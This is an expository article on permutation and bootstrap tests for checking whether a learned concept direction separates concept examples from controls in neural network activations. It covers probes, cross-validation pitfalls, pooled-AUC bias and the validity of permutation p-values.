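# Permutation and bootstrap tests of whether a concept direction separates concept examples from control examples in neural network activations

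## Concept examples, control examples and a learned direction

A concept direction is a vector that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations, so that activations for inputs showing some concept (an apology, a striped texture, a false statement) lie further along it than activations for inputs that lack it. Fitting is quick, but it returns a vector whether or not the network represents the concept. Researchers can use permutation and bootstrap tests to check the vector before relying on it. A permutation test shuffles the "concept" and "control" labels many times and compares the real result with the shuffled results. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the examples with replacement and measures how much the result varies.

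A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. An input's activation at a layer is the list of numbers the network computes for that input there. A language model computes a separate list for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so the researcher has to pick one token, often the last, or average over several. A list of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a concept direction is a direction in that space.

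The idea of fitting simple classifiers to activations starts with Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They trained a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, on each layer of an image network without changing the network itself. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

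Those probes predicted categories that the network had already learned to predict. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let users define their own concept, such as "striped", using only a set of example images. They trained a linear classifier to separate those images from random ones, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector (CAV). Some of their concept sets contained only 30 pictures from a search engine. They also acknowledged the method's weakness, which is that "using a randomly chosen set of images will still produce a CAV".

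The concept set contains inputs that show the concept, and the control set contains inputs to compare them with. The control set deserves as much thought as the concept set because the direction captures whatever distinguishes the two. In a skin-cancer application, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that changing the controls can substantially change what a concept activation vector (CAV) means. A good control set shares incidental features with the concept set, so that those features alone can't separate the two. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) looked for a direction for sycophancy, which in their data meant agreeing with a professor's false claim. In 29% of their control examples, the assistant agreed with a professor who was right, so a probe that detected only agreement would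 misclassify those examples.

One invented example will serve throughout. A researcher has 30 sentences in which somebody apologises and 120 in which nobody does. For each sentence the researcher records one activation of 4,096 numbers, at one layer of a language model. Given a direction $w$, the score of a sentence with activation $x$ is its position along that direction, the dot product

$$s(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_{j=1}^{4096} w_j x_j .$$

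A linear probe adds an intercept $b$ and classifies the sentence as an apology when $w \cdot x + b > 0$.

### Fitting the direction

The simplest recipe averages each set and subtracts:

$$w_{\text{DM}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0 = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i \in \text{concept}} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{120}\sum_{i \in \text{control}} x_i .$$

This difference of means has no settings to tune and pays no attention to how widely the sentences scatter around their averages.

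Logistic regression models the probability that a sentence belongs to the concept set as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$. With labels $y_i = +1$ for concept and $-1$ for control, it chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{150} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalises long vectors. If a plane can split the data perfectly, this term is needed because the fit could otherwise always be improved by making $w$ longer and would never converge.

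A linear support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice in work on CAVs, replaces the logarithm with a hinge:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{150} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

A sentence on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin contributes nothing to this sum. The boundary therefore depends only on the sentences at or inside the margin, the support vectors. In ordinary low-dimensional data these are a minority, but with many more dimensions than examples, most of the data can become support vectors. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this pattern in the activations of modern image networks. Logistic regression and the SVM also become more similar in this regime. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a logistic probe on separable data tends toward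 the maximum-margin direction, which an SVM is trained to find, as the probe's penalty shrinks to zero.

### Filters and patterns

The difference of means can point in a quite different direction from the two classifiers. In an example from brain imaging, one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the best classifier has weights $(1, -1)$, with half of its weight on a sensor that doesn't pick up the signal.

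Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a stronger example with two channels. The two groups have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so they differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the uninformative channel gets twice as much weight as the informative one. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, against 0.83 for channel 1 alone. Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, because they extract the signal. They call the vector along which the signal appears in the data, here $(1, 0)$, a pattern.

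The same algebra covers activations. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the activations within the two sets, a table of how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. The Fisher discriminant, the classical separating direction, is

$$w_{\text{Fisher}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

and it acts as a filter, while $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the pattern. The two coincide if the activations scatter equally in every direction, which real activations seldom do. Nor can anyone compute the filter directly from 150 sentences. The estimated $\Sigma$ is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of rank at most 148, so it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker get around this by using $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives back the difference of means, and a smaller one brings in more of the covariance.

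How much this matters depends on what the direction is for. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, to medical images so that they knew how the activations moved when the concept appeared. In every convolutional layer they examined, the difference of means was closer to that true direction, but the SVM's filter generally separated the images better. Filters may also be less repeatable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares how consistent each kind of direction is across topics. For English text in one model, the agreement was 0.724 for mean differences and 0.182 for probe weights. That comparison favors mean differences because it used the layers where they agreed best on separate topics. For Hausa in the same model, the gap was too uncertain to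 show which kind was more consistent.

### Separation and effect on the output

Two questions about a concept direction are easy to run together. One is whether the concept and control sets separate in the activations. The other is whether the model's output responds when the activation moves along the direction. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, put them as whether the network encodes a concept and whether its prediction uses it. Classification accuracy bears on the encoding. For the use, Kim and colleagues took the directional derivative

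$$S(x) = \nabla h(x) \cdot w ,$$

where $h$ is the part of the network that turns the activation $x$ into, say, the score for "zebra". A positive value means that a small step along the "striped" direction raises the zebra score. With language models, researchers more often take a large step: they add the direction to the activation while the model writes, and look at how the text changes. This is steering.

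The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best steers the model. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that difference-of-means probes classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression did, but their directions had more influence on the model's output. Later work mostly agrees. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models and found that the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was best for detection and the difference of means was best for steering with deception and high-stakes situations, but the order reversed for sycophancy. So a direction that clearly separates apologies from other sentences may still be a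 poor way to control what the model writes. Permutation and bootstrap tests of separation only assess whether the activations encode the concept, and they need a suitable test statistic to do that.

### Why separation on the fitting data proves nothing

Suppose the researcher fits a linear SVM with a very light penalty to the apology data and it classifies all 150 sentences correctly. To judge that result, the researcher needs to know how well the same procedure would do if the labels "concept" and "control" had no relation to the activations. The assumption that they have no relation is the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold they fixed beforehand, commonly 0.05. A test's false positive rate is how often it rejects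 the null hypothesis when it is true, and its power is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when a given real difference exists. A useful test keeps the false positive rate at or below the threshold and has as much power as the data allow.

Perfect accuracy on the fitting data is a poor test here because there are far more unknowns than equations. Finding a $w$ and a $b$ such that $w \cdot x_i + b = y_i$ for every sentence means solving 150 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless the activations are affinely dependent, a solution exists for any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips.

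Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem, published in 1965, says exactly how many labellings a plane can separate. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the proof, which adds points one at a time. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, consider only planes through the origin, and let $C(N,d)$ be the number of labellings that such planes can separate. Now add a point. If some separating plane for the old labelling can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, and the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. The labellings that yield two number $C(N, d-1)$, because forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension. Hence

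$$C(N+1, d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1), \qquad C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

When $N \le d$, the sum includes every non-zero binomial coefficient and equals $2^N$, the total number of labellings. With an intercept, the plane need not pass through the origin. This is equivalent to adding one dimension, so the guarantee extends to $d+1$ points.

For the apology data, $d + 1$ is 4,097 and $N$ is 150. There are about $3.2 \times 10^{31}$ ways to choose which 30 of the 150 sentences are labeled "concept", and for each of them a plane separates the two groups perfectly. A permutation test on training accuracy therefore returns p = 1, because the observed accuracy and every shuffled accuracy are 100%. This happens whether the layer encodes apologies flawlessly or the activations are random noise, so the test never raises a false alarm and never detects a real effect. A more tempting mistake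 is to skip the shuffling and compare 100% with the 80% accuracy of calling every sentence a control. That comparison looks like strong evidence of separation whatever the data.

Collecting enough sentences to stop a direction from separating random labels is hardly practical. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, calculate that a random labelling of $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions has an even chance of being separable at $N = 2(d+1)$, and that the chance drops steeply beyond that point when $d$ is large. For 4,096 dimensions, that means 8,194 sentences. The problem is worse in image networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues count 100,352 dimensions after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 and over a million in some newer models, and they fit their directions to 60 concept images and 60 random ones.

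The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which roughly means that no group of them lies in fewer dimensions than it has to. Three points on one line in a plane break this condition, and no straight line can separate the middle point from the outer two. Real activations can also break it, for instance if the same sentence appears in both sets. The researcher can check by adding a column of ones to the 150-by-4,096 table of activations and computing the rank of the resulting table. If the rank is 150, every labelling is separable. Even then, a heavy penalty $\lambda$ can keep a probe from reaching 100% training accuracy, in which case the p-value need not be exactly 1, but the training accuracy is still inflated.

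The difference of means isn't fitted to separate the sentences it averages, but it separates them even when their activations are pure noise. Suppose each of the 4,096 numbers in all 150 activations is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each concept sentence makes up one thirtieth of the concept mean, which raises its own score by about 4,096/30, or 137. Each control sentence likewise lowers its own score by about 4,096/120, or 34. The average scores of the two sets therefore differ by about 171, while the scores within each set have a standard deviation of only about 13, so a plot would show two clearly separate groups. Real activations concentrate their variation in fewer directions, which shrinks the effect, but noise spread evenly over only 100 dimensions would still put the average scores about two standard deviations apart.

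Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features could fit random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. They considered the loss on separate validation data more meaningful than the loss on the training data. In the noise example, the gap of 171 drops to zero on average for new sentences, because they were not used to compute either mean and so their labels do not affect their scores.

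## Measuring separation on held-out examples

The researcher can get this protection without writing new sentences by fitting the direction on some of the 150 sentences and scoring the rest, which are called the held-out examples. The researcher must then summarize the held-out scores as a single number, usually accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUC.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

Suppose there are $n_1$ held-out concept examples and $n_0$ held-out control examples, and the probe correctly classifies $c_1$ of the concept examples and $c_0$ of the controls. Then

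$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c_1 + c_0}{n_1 + n_0}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{c_0}{n_0}\right).$$

Balanced accuracy gives the two sets equal weight whatever their sizes, so calling every apology-data sentence a control earns 50% instead of 80%.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve in question, the ROC curve, comes from sliding a threshold down from above the highest score to below the lowest. Whenever the threshold passes a concept example, the curve steps up by $1/n_1$, and whenever it passes a control, the curve steps right by $1/n_0$. The strip under each rightward step therefore has a height equal to the share of concept examples that score higher than that control. Adding up the strips counts the concept-control pairs in the right order and divides by the number of pairs:

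$$\text{AUC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}, \qquad U = \sum_{i \in \text{concept}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{control}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Statisticians know $U$ as the Mann-Whitney statistic. AUC is thus the probability that a random concept example scores higher than a random control, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1.

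There is a shortcut for large sets. Rank all the scores from lowest to highest. A concept example with rank $r_i$ lies above $r_i - 1$ other examples, so the total over all concept examples is $R - n_1$, where $R$ is the sum of their ranks. This total includes $n_1(n_1-1)/2$ pairs made up of two concept examples, and subtracting them leaves

$$U = R - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}.$$

Suppose three of eight held-out sentences are apologies, with ranks 8, 7 and 5. The apologies ranked 8 and 7 each rank above all five controls, and the one ranked 5 ranks above every control except the one ranked 6. The apology therefore ranks higher in 14 of the 15 apology-control pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.933. The shortcut gives the same count, $8 + 7 + 5 - 6 = 14$.

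For the same eight scores, the accuracy depends on where the probe puts its threshold:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between ranks 4 and 5 | 87.5% | 90.0% | 0.933 |
| Between ranks 5 and 6 | 75.0% | 73.3% | 0.933 |
| Between ranks 6 and 7 | 87.5% | 83.3% | 0.933 |
| Above rank 8 | 62.5% | 50.0% | 0.933 |

A low accuracy can mean a poor direction or a good direction with a badly placed threshold. AUC avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It therefore suits the difference of means, which gives a direction but no threshold. Pahde and colleagues used the AUC of the dot product to compare how well different directions separated their medical images.

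AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how far apart they are. If the eight scores kept their ranks but moved so close together that a trivial change in wording would reorder them, the AUC would still be 0.933. When every concept example outscores every control, the AUC is 1 regardless of the size of the gap. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a usable detector, which needs a threshold that works on new sentences.

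### Splits and folds

The simplest design is a single split. The researcher might fit the direction on 24 apologies and 96 controls, then score the remaining 6 apologies and 24 controls. This is easy to analyse but wastes data. With only six held-out apologies, misclassifying one changes the balanced accuracy by more than eight percentage points, and a different random split could give quite a different result.

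In $k$-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the sentences into $k$ groups, called folds, and fits $k$ directions, each on all the folds but one. The researcher then uses each direction to score the fold left out of its fit. With five folds, every sentence gets one held-out score, and each fit uses 120 sentences. Stratified cross-validation keeps the share of concept examples as equal as possible across folds. The apology data divide exactly, with 6 apologies and 24 controls in each fold. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses 150 fits that each omit one sentence. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* states that leave-one-out estimates have more variance than estimates from larger folds but less bias, because the training sets are nearly full size.

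Repeated cross-validation randomly assigns the sentences to new folds several times and averages the results. This removes some of the variation caused by the random assignment, but it can't make up for having few sentences. In *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) repeated cross-validation ten times on simulated data. The standard deviation of the result fell only moderately, because most of the variation came from which examples were in the data set.

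Cross-validation assesses the procedure for finding a direction, not one particular direction. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, distinguish the accuracy of a single fitted classifier from the average accuracy of an algorithm over all the data sets it might receive. Five-fold cross-validation of the apology data fits five directions. If the researcher then fits a sixth direction to all 150 sentences for later use, no held-out examples remain to test it, and the cross-validated figure is a slightly pessimistic estimate of its performance.

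Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, used 10-fold cross-validation to measure the accuracy of concept activation vectors in image and text models. The concept and control sets were the same size, so the baseline was 50%. With only 30 or 50 examples per concept, accuracy was fairly low and, for some concepts, varied erratically from layer to layer. It was higher and more stable with larger sets, and highest with 1,000 examples.

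### What belongs inside the training folds

A sentence is properly held out only if it was not used in any choice that shaped the direction. These choices include fitting the vector, scaling the activations, and selecting the layer and the strength of the penalty $\lambda$.

Leaks that involve the labels distort the estimate most. Suppose the activations are pure noise, and the researcher first keeps the 20 dimensions, out of 4,096, in which the means of the full concept and control sets differ most. Five-fold cross-validation of a difference of means on those 20 dimensions gives an AUC of about 0.96. The AUC is this high because the held-out labels helped choose the dimensions, even though each fit omits the sentences it scores. If the researcher instead selects the dimensions separately for each fold, using only its 120 training sentences, the average AUC falls to 0.5.

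Choosing a layer or a penalty is a milder version of the same mistake. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the cross-validated AUC of the best one, that figure is partly due to luck. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated data with no difference between two classes, tuned classifiers to minimise the cross-validated error, and compared that error with the error on independent data. Parker and colleagues cite this work as showing that the lowest error found during tuning is too optimistic.

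Varma and Simon also tested a remedy, nested cross-validation. For the apology data, the researcher would set aside one outer fold of 30 sentences and run an inner cross-validation on the other 120 to choose the layer and the penalty. The researcher would then refit the probe on all 120 with those settings, score the 30, and repeat the process for each remaining outer fold. With 32 layers, five penalties and five folds at both levels, this takes 4,000 inner fits and five final ones. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, so the result applies to the whole procedure, including the search, not to any one layer.

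Scaling usually means subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It affects which direction a classifier finds. In Pahde and colleagues' experiments, scaling brought the classifiers' directions closer to the true concept direction, and they remark that researchers often skip it. The averages and standard deviations should come from the training sentences alone, but in practice people are less strict about this than about selection. Bohland, Saperstein and colleagues (2012), in *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis*, ranked more than 12,000 features inside the training folds but normalised the brain measurements over all subjects at once. Normalising this way uses no diagnoses, so it can't produce separation from noise as the selection of dimensions did. However, the held-out subjects were not entirely new to the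 procedure, and normalising from the training subjects alone takes almost no extra work.

### Why cross-validation can fall below chance

Even careful cross-validation can also underestimate accuracy. Suppose there are 30 apologies and 30 controls, and the activations carry no information about apologies. A classifier that finds nothing useful in the activations does best by predicting the larger class in its training set. Under leave-one-out, holding out an apology leaves 29 apologies and 30 controls, so the classifier predicts "control". Holding out a control makes it predict "apology", so it gets all 60 examples wrong.

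Parker and colleagues explain how real classifiers inherit this behaviour. Write $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ for how likely the activation $x$ is in each class, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ for the classes' shares of the training set. The log odds that $x$ belongs to the concept class are

$$\log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} + \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

When the activations carry little information about the class, predictions depend mostly on the class shares in the training folds. Every concept example in the test fold is missing from the training folds, so a class that is over-represented in the test fold is under-represented in training. The second term therefore shifts predictions away from the class that is over-represented in the test fold. Logistic regression and support vector machines don't compute this term explicitly, but their intercepts shift with the class shares, which has a similar effect.

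With 30 apologies and 120 controls, the majority vote is always "control" and the accuracy looks normal, but the AUC can be badly misleading. Suppose a useless classifier gives every sentence a score equal to the share of apologies in its training set. Under leave-one-out, each apology scores 29/149, or 0.195, and each control scores 30/149, or 0.201. If the researcher ranks all 150 scores together, all 3,600 concept-control pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.

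This is an extreme case, but the bias also appears in ordinary use. In simulations of 10-fold cross-validation on random data, Parker and colleagues saw pooled AUCs below 0.3. They also shuffled the labels of a breast cancer data set with 5,952 genes and found that unstratified cross-validation and leave-one-out both gave pooled AUCs below 0.5. If the apology direction has an AUC of 0.35, pooling is the first explanation to check, before concluding that the direction is reversed.

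Pooling scores from the five folds also adds noise, whatever the class shares, because the five directions differ in length and offset. A score of 2 from one direction may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. The noise pulls the AUC towards 0.5 even if the direction is good.

As a remedy for AUC, Parker and colleagues recommend computing it separately within each fold and averaging the results, so that no comparison crosses folds. This rules out leave-one-out, because a fold with a single sentence has no pair of apology and control to compare. For other measures, they suggest deleting a few random training examples so that every training set has the same class shares. Under leave-one-out, this means dropping a random control when the held-out sentence is an apology and a random apology when it is a control, which always leaves 29 apologies and 119 controls. Five or ten stratified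 folds of the apology data don't need this correction, because both classes divide evenly among the folds.

Another solution is to hold out one concept example and one control together, fit on the rest, and compare the two scores. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the concept example scores higher. This leave-pair-out design needs 3,600 fits for the apology data, which is quick for a difference of means but slow for an SVM. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) builds on this design and likewise attributes the bias of leave-one-out and many other schemes to pooling.

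This bias also depends on how the direction is computed. A difference of means with its threshold halfway between the two class averages assigns each sentence to the nearer average, regardless of the class proportions. Parker and colleagues found no significant bias of this kind in such nearest-mean classifiers. If the folds are badly stratified, a comparison with an SVM could therefore favour the difference of means for reasons unrelated to the activations.

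### Why the binomial test fails

Suppose a probe classifies 59 of 100 held-out sentences correctly, with equal sets. An obvious way to get a p-value is to treat each sentence as a coin toss and compute the probability of at least 59 heads:

$$p = \sum_{m=59}^{100} \binom{100}{m} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.04.$$

This is sound if the researcher fitted the probe once, on other data, and the held-out sentences are independent of one another. Even then, accuracy on a small set can vary widely by chance. With 60 sentences, random guessing gives an accuracy between about 37% and 63% in 95% of cases.

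Under cross-validation, the classifications of held-out sentences are no longer like independent coin tosses. In five-fold cross-validation of the apology data, any two training sets share 90 of their 120 sentences, and under leave-one-out they share 148 of 149. A few unusual sentences can therefore shift nearly all the directions the same way and cause errors in many folds. Each sentence also helps fit the directions used to score sentences in the other folds.

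In *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) generated 10,000 random data sets for each design, with 30 to 100 examples, and measured each test's false positive rate at a threshold of 0.05.

| Design | Binomial test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8–10% | 4% |
| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
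| 5 folds, repeated 10 times | 4–5% | 5% |
| 2 folds, repeated 10 times | 0–1% | 5% |

The binomial test was too lenient for some designs and too strict for others, and there is no simple correction because the number of dimensions also matters. For a linear SVM with leave-one-out cross-validation and 100 examples, the test's false positive rate was 13% with 40 dimensions, 5% with 4,000 and 2% with 10,000. The 5% rate does not show that the test is reliable for real activations with 4,096 dimensions, because the simulated dimensions were independent and those of real activations are not.

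The same paper shows both kinds of error in real data. Among 16 patients with severe brain damage, three were following commands above chance according to the binomial test, but only one of them was according to the permutation test. In a study of Parkinson's disease, a classifier separated 14 patients from 15 healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 62%. This was below the binomial test's threshold of 66%, but it was significant under the permutation test.

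Repeating cross-validation can lead researchers to count the same examples more than once in a binomial test. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 84 of 150 sentences, 75 from each set, for a binomial p-value of about 0.08. If the researcher repeats the cross-validation ten times and counts 840 successes in 1,500 trials, the p-value drops to about two in a million, although there are still only 150 sentences. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* warns that counting repeats as trials greatly overstates significance. In the same simulated experiment, a binomial test that counted each of 15 test blocks once never rejected the null hypothesis in 1,000 data sets, where about 50 rejections would have been expected.

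### Classifiers as two-sample tests

Checking whether a classifier beats chance is an indirect way of checking whether two sets of points come from the same distribution. Statisticians have tested that directly for much longer, with what they call two-sample tests. The classic one uses Hotelling's statistic, the squared distance between the two averages after adjusting for covariance:

$$T^2 \propto (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

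High-dimensional variants don't use the inverse of $\Sigma$, which can't be computed from the apology data. The simplest one drops $\Sigma$ and keeps only $\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2$, the squared length of the difference of means.

For the apology data, that squared length equals the gap between the two sets' average scores when the researcher scores the same sentences that produced the direction. It was about 171 in the earlier example of pure noise, but it still works as a test statistic. Shuffling the labels of the noise would give values around 171, with a standard deviation of about 4. A true difference between the averages with a squared length of 15 would raise the observed value to about 186, clearly above the shuffled values. Unlike training accuracy, the squared length has no upper limit, so a direct test can use all 150 sentences without holding any out.

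Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, worked out how much power the classifier route gives up. They considered two normal distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$, equal sets, half of the $n$ examples for training and half for testing, and a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to $n$. For a true difference $\delta$ between the averages, the power of the direct test based on squared length is approximately

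$$\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha + \frac{n \lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\sqrt{32\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% false positive rate, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Sigma$. For the accuracy of the matching linear classifier, the formula is the same except that $32$ becomes $32\pi$. The accuracy test therefore has a relative efficiency of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.564, and needs about 177 examples to match the direct test with 100.

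Rosenblatt and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in small samples, using simulations with 40 examples and 23 dimensions. They attribute it partly to the examples set aside for testing and partly to the coarseness of accuracy, which can take only about as many values as there are held-out examples. In brain scans of people listening to voices and other sounds, their direct test found 1,232 regions that distinguished the two, while a cross-validated SVM found 441. Both used the same shuffling scheme and error control. Their conclusion that accuracy tests are "never optimal" is too sweeping for practical use, because it means only that some better test exists. In their simulations, neither type of test had a clear advantage when the groups differed in directions where the data vary little.

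A direct test can also fail completely when it doesn't suit the data. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) compares a popular direct test, maximum mean discrepancy, with two tests based on random forests. In one setting with normal data, maximum mean discrepancy detected the difference in 94% of runs. The forest test detected it in 63% of runs when it used estimated class probabilities and in 51% when it used only yes-or-no predictions. With heavy-tailed Cauchy data, the two forest tests detected the difference in 95% and 86% of runs, while maximum mean discrepancy detected it in only 4%, no more than would be expected from false alarms.

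Converting the forest's estimates to yes-or-no predictions reduced the test's power in both settings. This is a reason to test a concept direction with AUC, which uses the full ranking of the scores, rather than accuracy. In 2004, Jerome Friedman proposed a similar method that trains a classifier on all the data, scores every point, and compares the two sets of scores with a test such as Mann-Whitney. For the apology data, the scores must come from held-out sentences, because a lightly penalised probe can separate its training sentences under any labelling.

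Kim, Ramdas and colleagues advise using a tailored direct test when data are scarce and the likely difference is easy to specify, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the difference is hard to describe. The apology data are scarce, and a shift in the average activation is the natural difference to look for, so the squared length of the difference of means is a good choice for detecting whether the sets differ at all. It doesn't measure how reliably the direction would pick out apologies in new text, so the researcher needs the held-out AUC for that.

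## The permutation test, step by step

To interpret a held-out AUC of 0.70, the researcher needs to know what AUCs the same calculation gives when the labels are meaningless. No simple formula gives those values for cross-validated scores, so the researcher has to get them from the data by shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation.

### The null hypothesis

Let $X$ be the 150-by-4,096 table of activations and $y$ the list of labels. The null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable. For every way $\sigma$ of reordering the 150 labels,

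$$(X, y) \overset{d}{=} (X, \sigma y),$$

where the symbol in the middle means that both sides have the same joint distribution. In other words, somebody who saw all 150 activations without their labels would have to treat each of the $3.2 \times 10^{31}$ ways of picking 30 concept sentences as equally likely.

This holds if all 150 activations are independent draws from a single distribution. Random assignment would also guarantee it, as in a drug trial, but researchers can't randomly assign whether a sentence is an apology, because its content determines that. It therefore depends on how the researcher collected the sentences, and fails if, for example, several of them share a template. The hypothesis also requires the two sets to have the same distribution, not just the same average, so a difference in spread violates it too.

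### The algorithm

1. Before looking at any result, fix the layer, the statistic $T$ (say, the average AUC over five folds), the rules for making folds and choosing the penalty, and the number of shuffles $B$.
2. Run the procedure with the true labels and call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Shuffle the labels. The activations stay where they are, and the 30 "concept" labels land on a random 30 of the 150 sentences. The set sizes therefore remain 30 and 120.
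4. Run the whole procedure again with the shuffled labels, including any selection, tuning, fitting and scoring, and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $B$ shuffled results, $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
6. Let $b$ be the number of shuffled results that are at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

Step 4 repeats the whole procedure because skipping part of it can produce a false positive. In the earlier pure-noise example, choosing the best 20 dimensions with all the labels produced a cross-validated AUC of about 0.96. If every shuffle repeats that choice with its own labels, the shuffled AUCs also come out near 0.96, and the test keeps its usual false-positive rate. If the shuffles instead reuse the 20 dimensions chosen with the true labels, they can't match the real result, and the p-value is tiny. Repeating the choice can therefore keep the p-value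 valid despite the leak, but the AUC of 0.96 is still inflated.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses probes to look for signs that a language model saw benchmark questions during training. Braun subtracted an estimated baseline from the probes' accuracy and at first made a subtler omission, keeping that baseline fixed across the shuffles and so leaving out its variation. When Braun re-estimated the baseline on other random splits, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results. Including this variation raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

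Each shuffle should also give each sentence a label that stays the same throughout cross-validation. *MVPA permutation schemes*, a paper on classifying brain scans, calls this the dataset-wise scheme and compares it with a fold-wise scheme that relabels each fold independently. Under the fold-wise scheme, the same sentence can be labelled an apology for fitting one direction and a control for fitting the next. No single relabelling of the data could produce both labels, so the proof that follows doesn't cover this scheme.

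### Why the p-value is valid

Under the null hypothesis, with the activations held fixed, the true labelling is a uniformly random draw from all possible labellings. Each shuffled labelling is also such a draw, and it is independent of the true one, because a uniformly random reordering is equally likely to produce any labelling from any starting point. The true labelling and the $B$ shuffled ones are therefore $B+1$ independent draws from the same distribution. The statistics computed from them are too, so $T_{\text{obs}}$ is equally likely to occupy any place in their ranking.

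Now write $k$ for $\alpha(B+1)$ rounded down, where $\alpha$ is the threshold. The p-value is at most $\alpha$ only if no more than $k$ of the $B+1$ results, counting $T_{\text{obs}}$ itself, are as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$. At most $k$ results can be in that position, and by symmetry

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \frac{k}{B+1} \le \alpha.$$

The argument holds for any number of dimensions, any classifier and any distribution of activations. It also holds for any $B$.

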